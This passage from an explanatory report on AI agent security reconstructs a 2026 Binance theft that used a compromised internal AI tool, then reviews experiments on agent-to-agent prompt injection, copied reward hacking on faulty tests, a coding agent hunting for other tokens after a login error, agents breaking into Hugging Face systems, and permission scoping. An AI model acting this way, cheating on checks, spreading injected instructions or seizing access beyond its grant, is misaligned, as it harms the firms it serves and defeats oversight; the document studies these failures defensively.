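Most of what is known comes from a statement Binance published on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes it at length. In June, an engineer who maintained the wallet systems, "Engineer A", was trying to set up an AI coding assistant when he clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance detected the malware, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what work he and his colleagues did.

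In September, someone posing as a project director contacted "Engineer B" through a genuine recruitment site. A supposed HR officer held the first interview and shared a social media account with personal photos to win his trust. Near the end of a second interview, Engineer B received a coding test to download onto his work computer. When he set up the test, hidden malware ran, replaced part of a legitimate development tool, and connected to the attackers' server. Binance's security software did not detect the malware.

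On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of Engineer A and "Engineer C", who wrote wallet software. On Engineer A's machine they found a token for deploying containers. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, so the token let them run a program of their choice on Binance's servers. On 29 October they logged in to Engineer C's computer, deployed a container with Engineer A's credentials and started a malicious script.

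The script called Binance's wallet-signing service. A cryptocurrency transfer is valid only if it is signed with the wallet's private key, and this service signed transfers from the exchange's hot wallets, the ones it keeps online to pay customers. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued within hours of the theft, reported no evidence that a private key had leaked. The thieves did not need to copy a key, because the service would sign what their script submitted.

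Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five hot wallets sent the attackers 233.46 million of the cryptocurrency XRP. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) puts the first wave, including transfers in other currencies, at almost $400 million. After Binance noticed and began to investigate, the attackers took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin.

### Which arrow to remove

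On the graph, the path has four kinds of arrow.

| From | To | Date in 2026 | Kind of arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers | Engineer B's computer | September | A person deceived |
| Engineer B's computer | Engineer A's and Engineer C's machines | 20 October | An AI tool's authority |
| Engineer A's token, used from Engineer C's computer | A container that can call the signing service | 29 October | A stored credential |
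| The container | The hot wallets | 29 October | A wallet-signing service |

The table leaves out the June malware because Binance closed that route before the attackers got any further through it. They probably learned from the malware whose machines to look for in October.

The arrows form a chain, so removing any one of them would have broken this path. The attackers could have found a way around some removals more easily than others.

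The deceived engineer was the part of the attack that the attackers could most easily have replaced. Binance said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, including fake job offers, malicious browser extensions and malware disguised as developer tools. Counting the interview, one of 58 known attempts led to a lasting break-in. A company that faces this many attempts a year should expect about one to succeed, even with good defences that stop 98% of them.

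Without the AI tool, the attackers would have controlled one engineer's computer and needed another route to the wallet team, perhaps through shared code. Binance has not said what Engineer B could access on his own, so it is unclear how hard finding that route would have been.

Removing the token would have forced the attackers to find another way to deploy a container. Requiring a second engineer to approve each deployment might also have worked, but not if Engineer C could approve Engineer A's requests, since the attackers controlled both machines. A shorter-lived token would have helped less. The attackers held the token for up to nine days, but they could probably have taken a fresh one while they controlled Engineer A's machine.

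The signing service is the best place for a limit because, as far as the published account shows, every route to the hot wallets ended there. A limit there works regardless of which employee the attackers deceive or which tool they hijack. Binance could not remove the service's access to the hot wallets, since an exchange has to pay withdrawals, but it could have limited what the service would sign or kept less money in those wallets.

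### Why transfers continued after the halt

The theft continued for at least 80 minutes after Binance suspended withdrawals. At 22:35 UTC, Brooks (2026) reported in *Binance Pauses Withdrawals Amid Potential Security Investigation* that the pause was already in force. The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, went through at 23:56 UTC, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Greig also reports thefts after the suspension.

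The attackers used EIP-7702, a feature of Ethereum that lets a wallet delegate control to a smart contract, a program that runs on the network. They set up a contract to empty wallets. Tomlin (2026), in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*, found that they used delegation against at least one address and ordinary transfers for others. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* traces the delegation on Ethereum's public ledger. At 20:20 UTC, a transaction with 50 signed authorisations put the attackers' code in control of one hot wallet. Four minutes later, a single call took 167,464 ether and 1.6 billion USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar, from the wallet. Together they were worth about $2 billion at that evening's prices.

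Once a wallet had signed the delegation, the contract could spend from it without another signature from Binance. The halt shut down Binance's own withdrawal system, so customers could not withdraw their money, but the thieves could still move funds because their transfers did not pass through that system.

Cancelling a delegation also takes the wallet's signature. Binance had distributed its signing so that no single private key could immediately authorise a cancellation, as Radar Digital explains. This makes a key harder to steal, but during the attack it slowed the defenders, who had to invent a procedure for revoking delegations. They finished revoking one wallet's delegation at 00:10 UTC, 14 minutes after the last theft.

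Putting the halt in the wrong place probably caused only a small part of the loss. The final transfer was worth less than $7 million, and Greig describes the thefts after the suspension as "millions more". But the first wave and the $2 billion call together took more than a third of the total within 19 minutes. Even a well-placed switch would have been too late to save that money if a person had to understand the alert before pressing the switch.

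An automatic limit in the signing service could have acted in time. With a cap of $100 million an hour across all hot wallets, the attackers could have taken at most $400 million in the four hours they were active. But a cap that added up the value of transfers would have counted the delegation as zero, because signing it moved no money. The service would have had to refuse delegations, or count each one as a transfer of everything in the wallet. The cap would also have made customers wait on days of heavy withdrawals, which might have started a panic.

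The thieves did face one stop control. The companies that issue USDT and USDC, another dollar-pegged currency, can block an address, and every transfer of their coins has to pass that check. They froze about $2 billion at the first address that received the stolen funds, which was most of the $2.85 billion that Binance reported as frozen or intercepted by 3 November. Some 435 million USDT had apparently been moved before the freeze. Ether has no issuer who can block it, and on 30 October 195,460 stolen ether sat untouched in a new, publicly visible wallet.

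A pause button for an AI agent can also be in the wrong place. If the clerk's firm pauses its support agent by closing the chat window, a job the agent started on another server may keep running, and a mail-forwarding rule it created or a token it gave to an outside application may keep working. The firm has to be able to stop the agent at the mail server and at each tool's server, and to cancel any permissions the agent has passed on. It can test this by pausing the agent halfway through a harmless task and checking the servers' logs for further actions.

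### What Binance has not published

Binance has not said publicly what the AI tool could do or under whose authority it acted. The tool may have been an agent that could run commands on employees' machines, or a coding assistant that several teams shared. The attackers may have given it instructions through Engineer B's login, planted text for it to read, or altered its software. Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" fits all of these possibilities.

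Press accounts of the step on 20 October also differ. Muncaster writes that the attackers compromised two employees' machines. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that they gained control of "the systems used by two wallet developers". Radar Digital refers to the engineers' "environments". If these were workspaces that the AI tool hosted on a server, the attackers may have needed only the tool's ordinary access to them, whereas taking over two separate laptops would have required much more authority.

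Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. A company would normally rebuild any system that intruders had used, so this is only weak evidence that the old controls were too loose. The published accounts also leave out whether the deployment token had an expiry date, whether anyone had to approve new containers and what limits the signing service enforced.

Binance is withholding technical details that could help other attackers, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026), a Turkish report on the statement. Independent security firms are to review the preliminary findings.

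### How a shared AI tool can link employees

Published analysis of shared agents describes how such a tool could link employees whose access was separate, but it is not evidence of what happened at Binance.

A tool may act with its own authority, like Goel's assistant, which used the company's credentials to serve every developer. If such a tool can also run commands on staff computers, an intruder on one computer can use it as a confused deputy by asking it to run commands on another.

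An agent with no special rights can still spread an attack if it reads material that others can change. Parisel's graph includes this kind of link. An intruder on Engineer B's computer might add a malicious instruction to a shared store of notes or code. When Engineer A's copy of the assistant reads the instruction, it may carry it out with Engineer A's permissions. Each copy has only its own user's rights, so a permissions audit would find nothing wrong.

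A shared command tool can greatly increase the chance that an attacker reaches a critical computer. Suppose a firm has 200 engineers, one of whom can deploy programs to the payment servers, and each engineer's computer has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year. If the computers are separate, the chance that an attacker reaches the deploying engineer's computer is 1%. If a shared tool lets any engineer's computer command any other, an attacker can start from any of the 200, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This is a worst case, since few tools would give every user that power. But even a tool that let one attack in ten through would raise the chance to about 19%.

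The firm can lower this risk by running each request with only the requester's rights, and by giving staff who handle payments a separate copy of the tool with its own notes and code. That makes the tool less useful, because much of its value comes from drawing on what other teams know.

### The AI tool or the ordinary controls

Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element in the theft. In his view, the other steps needed no AI, and the case stood out because the victim had AI, whether or not the attackers did.

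Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra emphasized ordinary laptop controls. He told Muncaster that companies should expect employees to attend job interviews during working hours, and should control what they can download and run on work computers and what permissions they have. He conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting work. A rule against running unfamiliar code is hard to apply to engineers whose job requires it.

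Segal is right that the other methods were familiar. North Korean groups had used fake interviews and infected laptops against cryptocurrency companies for years. It is harder to judge whether the AI tool was new in a way that matters for defence. The controls discussed for Stryker would apply if the tool could run commands on other people's machines, as a remote management console does, but they would not have been enough if the attackers manipulated it with planted text.

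For a firm deciding what to fix first, the case for ordinary controls is stronger than the case for changing the AI tool. The tool got the attackers to two more machines, but they could reach the money only because one of those machines held a deployment token and the signing service accepted the container's requests. Limits on either the token or the signing service would also have protected Binance from an attacker who reached Engineer A without any AI tool, as one did in June. Binance's list of repairs includes tighter device controls and stricter wallet-service checks as well as the rebuilt tool.

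## Experiments on how one agent's failure spreads to others

At Binance, an AI tool linked employees whose access had been separate. AI agents can become linked without sharing a tool or a credential, because they read one another's messages, files and memory. One agent can therefore write text that leads another to take actions the first agent's own token does not allow.

### Influence as a second kind of arrow

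Most arrows on the graph so far have meant command. An influence arrow from u to v means that v reads what u writes and may act on it. Each influence arrow has a weight q, the chance that text from u gets v to do what an attacker wants. The expected reach of a compromised agent is then

Σ P(w) · value(w), summed over every node w,

where P(w) is the chance that the attacker gets to w through any combination of command and influence. If every q is zero, the sum equals D(v), the value within reach through command alone.

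Suppose the clerk's agent writes invoice summaries to a shared folder, and a payments agent reads them before paying suppliers. The clerk's agent has no access to the bank. But if one false summary in 20 leads to a payment to the attacker, and the payments agent can send $200,000 before anyone stops it, the shared folder adds $10,000 to the expected loss from a takeover of the clerk's agent.

The hard part is estimating q, which depends on the model, the text and the reader's instructions.

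### Injected text that passes from agent to agent

Lee and Tiwari (2024) first showed that a malicious prompt can copy itself from agent to agent like a computer virus, according to *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026). OpenAI disclosed a simple example in September 2026, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026). An email contained an instruction to reply in Spanish and paste the whole email into the reply. The agent that read it did so, and its reply carried the instruction to the next agent. OpenAI's researchers saw this only in controlled tests with weaker models and knew of no real attack. But the clerk's agent can read mail and send routine replies, so it has all the permissions such an email needs to spread.

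In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on. In one experiment, six coding agents shared a project. The researchers gave one agent an ideology and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the ideology when the experiment ended. A call for AI supremacy spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideologies spread much less when the first agent could message only one other, which then had to persuade the rest.

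In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and afterwards kept only what they had saved in files. Some of the texts told them to delete a user's files or run an unknown program. Agents that had saved the text among their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that a text with infection probability p tends to spread if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. Two meetings are enough at 55%, while six are needed at 17%. A firm can therefore slow the spread of such texts by not letting agents rewrite their own standing instructions.

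Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to those instructions made agents almost completely immune. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop new texts to defeat it. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the danger a "real but currently limited risk". They did not use the most advanced injection techniques, so a determined attacker might do better.

Defences between agents also help. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that four changes to the design of a six-agent system cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

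### Copied cheating

An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from another agent's work without being told to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Vaid set the hypotheses and the analysis before running each experiment.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automated check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not.

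Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in 14 of the 17 experiments, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated when the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 agents and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5 agents never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

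The low rate among lone agents depends partly on the wording of their instructions. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when it was left out.

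Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it also cheated. Removing rejected code might work better, though Vaid did not test this. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When the record did not label the cheat, one warning in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

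Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. Some of this cheating may not have been copied, because in a separate test 14% of agents cheated when the six teammates they saw were all honest and had failed.

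The spread of cheating in these experiments differs from an attacker's takeover. The agents copied a shortcut to a goal they already had, which was to pass the tests. An attacker's instruction, such as emailing the payroll to a stranger, would not have served that goal, so 94% is not an estimate of q for such an instruction. Each agent also worked in its own copy of the task and did not gain anyone else's permissions. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

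The habit also disappeared when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore be an easy way to contain copied behaviour, although the texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed persisted through restarts because they led agents to save them.

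### Failures that no agent checks for

Dividing work among agents can allow a failure even if no agent copies or obeys another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders.

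Teams of agents running Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two least capable models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its results on another task.

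Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and less likely to fix any harm they found. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the gap disappeared. In the news task, however, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

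The researchers then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. On average, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, about the same gain as using a single agent. Adding a safety document written by the manager raised the gain to 32 points and gave the most reliable results. Mutual review did not close the gap, and neither did telling all eight coders that each was responsible. All these results come from Claude models.

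A safety lead is harder to combine with compartments. The coders in the experiment already shared one workspace, so naming a lead changed that agent's instructions but not its access. In a firm that gives each agent access only to its own part of a system, a lead would need access to every part, so an injection that compromised the lead could damage them all. The firm could let the lead test the whole system and block a release without letting it edit anything. That would limit the damage but might lose some of the benefit, since the lead in the experiment could make repairs itself.

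### Bad workers and bad coordinators

Many teams have a coordinator, an agent that divides a task among workers and combines their results. This arrangement might limit the damage from a bad worker while increasing the damage from a bad coordinator.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) provided early support for the first half in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent faulty at a time in six systems that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long since surpassed. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent hands its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat groups and by 5.5% in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2%, so the exact figures are doubtful. The ranking is more trustworthy because it held for both models and both ways of introducing errors.

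Huang and colleagues explain that the top agent in a hierarchy saw several answers to the same question and could discard a bad one. A coordinator that gives every worker a different job can't compare answers this way because it receives only one for each job.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, damaged or dropped messages between agents and found a very different ranking of team structures. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies, mainly because the agent that needed a piece of evidence could get it by another route. These were faults rather than attacks, but in both studies the strongest structure gave an agent a second source for the same information. When there is an attacker, a second source also adds risk, because it gives injected text another route to the agent.

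The evidence on bad coordinators is mixed in quality. Huang and colleagues found that a faulty agent assigning work did more harm than a faulty worker, but the difference was only seven or eight of 164 programming problems, and they tested this in a chain and a flat group rather than a hierarchy. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents debated each question before a coordinator gave the final answer. With GPT-4o, three colluding workers turned 28.3% of correct answers into wrong ones, while a compromised coordinator did so every time. The researchers had instructed the coordinator to answer wrongly, so this result reflects its authority, not how easily an outsider could mislead it. Newer models resist bad workers much better, and with GPT-6 Astra the three colluding workers changed only 3.3% of correct answers.

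Workers that are not malicious can also mislead a coordinator. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the user had asked only for a change of address, but injected text led the agents to a bill containing a payment instruction. An agent working alone read the bill and did not pay it. In a team of five, two agents at first recommended paying. After one round of discussion, all five recommended it, and the coordinator sent the money.

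*OMNI-LEAK* (2026) argues that a compromised worker can do limited damage because only the coordinator knows the whole system. But the paper's own attack got around this limit by reaching the coordinator through a worker. Access controls stopped an outsider from asking for private data directly, yet text planted in a database could pass through the worker that read it, compromise the coordinator and cause a leak.

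Suppose ten workers each manage 100 laptops, and an attacker takes over one worker. In a flat team, the compromised worker's messages have an independent 10% chance of misleading each of the other nine. In a hierarchy, the worker can message only a coordinator that commands all ten, also with a 10% chance of misleading it. Counting only these first messages, the attacker reaches an average of 190 laptops in either structure.

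| Structure | Expected laptops reached | Chance of reaching more than the first 100 | Chance of reaching all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat team | 190 | 61% | 1 in a billion |
| Hierarchy | 190 | 10% | 10% |

The hierarchy usually limits the damage from a bad worker, but when it fails, it loses everything. The flat team would lose more if newly misled agents passed messages on. The hierarchy is better if the firm can make its coordinator much harder to mislead than a worker, perhaps by having workers return numbers or fixed choices instead of free text. Real teams may not behave like either row, and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of the field, lists the effect of a compromised agent's position as an open question.

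### The same model behind every agent

The flat team's one-in-a-billion chance assumes that each agent resists or gives in independently. If all ten run on the same model, text that misleads one may mislead the rest. An attacker can then send the same email to all ten without relying on messages between agents. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of being misled by such an email. If the agents respond independently, the attack reaches 100 laptops on average and almost never all 1,000. If they always respond alike, the average is still 100, but one attack in ten reaches every laptop. Separate credentials do not prevent this, because each misled agent uses its own valid credential on its own 100 laptops.

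Real copies fall in between, since the same text can work in one run and fail in the next. But the differences between models are large. In the experiment with pairs of agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to texts that spread among copies of GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

A firm could therefore run five agents on one model and five on another, but this helps less if the second model is easier to mislead. Suppose 30% of emails mislead the second model. The average loss then doubles to 200 laptops, and if the two models fail independently, the chance of losing all 1,000 falls from 10% to 3%. They may not fail independently, since Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the harmful instructions they had developed against Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, although different companies make the two models. If every email that misleads the first model also misleads the second,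 the firm doubles its average loss and still has a 10% chance of losing all 1,000 laptops.

Using a different model makes more sense for an agent that monitors others, because it adds a check without giving a weaker model control of any laptops. Cooperative AI's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends choosing monitors from a different model family. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the workers and still rejected nearly every cheat, so a shared model does not always defeat the check. But those cheats were not written to persuade the reviewer, whereas an attacker can write injected text that targets both the monitor and the worker.

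Agents may also share infrastructure. In July 2026, a shared service weakened the isolation between test environments, and AI agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A firm that wants to keep its agents separate has to look for any place where one agent can leave text that another will read, even if neither holds the other's credentials.

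## Experiments in narrowing what an agent may do

A misled agent uses permissions it properly holds, so separate credentials and a mix of models still leave each agent able to do harm within its own scope. The remaining option is to shrink that scope to fit the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should authorise each action separately instead of trusting an agent broadly from the start. A system can narrow an agent's permissions at five levels: the tools it can see, the calls it may make at a given moment, the arguments of those calls, the data those calls return and the authority a sub-agent receives.

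### One refund at five levels

Suppose the clerk's firm also sells lamps online and has an agent for customer service. An employee types "refund order 1182", which was for an $80 lamp. The firm could still refund 10,000 orders, worth $800,000 in all.

| Level | What the agent gets for this task | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Order lookup, parcel tracking, refunds | Deleting accounts or exporting the customer list |
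| Allowed call | One refund, after looking up the order | Repeated refunds |
| Arguments | Order 1182, at most $80, to the card that paid | Refunding other orders or paying an attacker's card |
| Returned data | Items, price and refund status | Leaking the customer's address and order history |
| Sub-agent | Tracking for order 1182 only | A misled parcel checker issuing refunds |

Limiting the arguments an agent can pass to its tools reduces the blast radius the most. An agent with only three tools can still refund every order. Allowing it one refund lowers the possible loss to the price of the most expensive order, and fixing the order number lowers it to $80.

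Ordinary credentials rarely restrict an agent to the specific action its user requested. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that an OAuth scope covers an operation, such as starting a transfer, but not the details of the transfer. A token with a $500 limit lets an agent pay $499 when its user said $100. Agent software often has a similar gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that the frameworks control which tools an agent sees but by default do not authorise each call.

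*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before any agent reads the project's files. An agent that delegates work proposes a grant for each sub-agent, which must fit under that ceiling. Because the ceiling is already set, an injection in a file might affect how the agents divide their authority, but not how much they have in total.

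### Permissions computed from the task

Writing a new set of permissions by hand for each refund would usually take longer than the refund itself. Noyan (2026) tested a way to generate them automatically before the agent starts work in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The employee's department determines the maximum permissions the agent can receive. A small language model, used as a classifier, predicts from the task text which permissions the task needs. If two permissions would be dangerous together, rules drawn from the company's written policy then remove one of them.

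Suppose someone in Finance asks an agent to email an auditor some figures from the company database. Finance's ceiling allows reading the database and sending external email, and the classifier selects both permissions. The rules normally forbid this pair to prevent leaks, but they make an exception for Finance, which has to write to auditors. The agent starts work with only those two permissions.

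The experiment used 600 office tasks that a language model had written for a fictional company with six departments. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it needed. The classifier trained on 500 tasks, and Noyan tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for one, two or three points depending on its risk, and an agent with all 15 scored 31.

Department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the points, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. About 4.9 points per task remained, of which only about 0.5 came from permissions the task did not need.

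The 84.4% also includes needed permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Of the 100 tasks, 23 lost at least one permission they needed. These tasks would have failed or required asking someone for more access. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should remove needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct) of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions.

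At one setting, the small classifier granted an unneeded permission on 23% of tasks and withheld a needed one on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model given six examples, withheld needed permissions less often (11% of tasks) but granted unneeded ones more often (42%). Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the small classifier's excess grants and a third of their risk. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would help more than a better classifier, because the database permission covers both harmless and sensitive data.

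The policy rules removed nothing, because the classifier never granted a pair they forbade. Noyan then left the classifier out to simulate an attacker getting past it. Without it, the rules cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. Applying the rules only when an agent tries to use the second permission should avoid most of these blocks, though Noyan did not test this.

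The 84.4% figure is a share of permissions, not of attacks. Every task in the dataset was legitimate and Noyan ran no attacks, so it is unknown how many the system would prevent.

### Whether a withheld credential is enough

Noyan had earlier argued in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however well it reasons or evades oversight. This stays true of the credential itself as agents become more capable, whereas monitoring them for bad behaviour gets harder. The classifier does not have to keep up with the agent either, because it judges the user's request and not the agent's work.

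A capable agent may still find another credential that gives the same access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that met a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. In the clerk's firm, such an agent could have found the console password in the shared spreadsheet. It might also persuade an agent with more access to act for it. Withholding a credential therefore protects a resource only if no other path on the graph leads to it. An agent can also misuse the permissions its task does need, so the Finance agent could still email the database to a stranger.

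The weakest point is the task text. Noyan assumes that the classifier interprets it correctly, and acknowledges that an attacker who can influence the text can cause too much access to be granted. Suppose the firm automatically turns each customer's email into a task. A customer who writes "refund my order, and check the database for anyone else with this problem" has in effect asked for database access. If the department's ceiling permits it, the agent receives a valid credential before it has done anything suspicious.

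The firm can close this route for routine work. An employee picks "refund" and an order number from a form, the system computes the permissions from the form, and the agent sees the customer's email only after that. This is harder for open-ended requests, where the text is the only description of the job.

### Showing an agent the price of its permissions

Permissions computed in advance also work badly when a task changes halfway through. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. One broad type of token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A token limited to those tools would be much safer, but the user might next ask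 the assistant to repair a failing build, which involves writing code.

Under their proposal, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and leases more as it needs them, up to a limit set by its owner. The leases draw on a budget that refills slowly:

cost per minute = s · Σ h · w, summed over the current leases.

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. A session with one of these three has s = 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and a session with two has s = 3. The system refuses the third regardless of the budget. Ending a lease does not lower s, because the agent may remember what it read.

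The agent sees these prices while it plans. In a worked example, the agent has already read public issues, which count as untrusted text, so reading the project's code costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository is a way to send data out, so adding it raises the price to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The repair costs 93 units if the agent reads first and leases write access for only the six minutes it needs, compared with 240 if it leases both for 20 minutes at the start.

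Later in the example, an issue contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant leases one private repository a minute, at a rising price, and holds eight when it can't afford another. The rule against the forbidden combination prevents the leak by refusing write access to a public repository. The budget only limits how much the assistant can read, and copying private code may take seconds. The example is a simulation with numbers Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose for illustration, and they leave open whether agents would respond to the prices.

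*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version with no budget. The researchers gave eight models 544 tasks, each with six tools that could do the job, three of them ordinary and three much more powerful than the task needed. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal HR system or write directly to the staff database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked. In some runs, each tool's description ended with a note on its privilege, such as "administer, cost 9/10".

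The notes had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B, which used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one in 19.1% of tasks, down from 38.4%. But it often tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway.

| What Qwen3.5-397B received | Used a powerful tool early | Finished without any powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 21.5% |
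| Instruction to use the least privilege and retry | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

Notes giving each tool's response time did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any model, so the content of the privilege notes mattered. Some models tended to give up instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it usually stopped after the errors and finished only 19.9% of tasks without the extra instruction.

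This experiment concerned careless choices, not attacks. An attacker could use an injection to tell an agent to ignore the prices, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa note that prices may even reveal which resources are sensitive. Privilege notes are an easy way to reduce unnecessary use of powerful tools, but a firm still needs limits that the agent cannot ignore.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

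Most of these systems sometimes ask a person for more access. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

The approval rate alone does not show that people were careless. If 990 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100%, but lets through all ten dangerous requests. Telling the two apart requires counting how many dangerous requests people approve.

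Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid testers responded to approval prompts. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. This decline is much better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading after many prompts. However, the testers had none of their own work at risk, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

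At that rate, requiring a second person's approval would add little protection if that person read no more carefully than the first. Two such reviewers, deciding independently, would both approve about 75% (0.864²) of dangerous commands. Fewer, more complete requests may work better. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections were probably about coding style rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read a request that describes a whole job. An employee might carefully read "refund order 1182, $80, to the original card" but not five separate prompts for the same refund.

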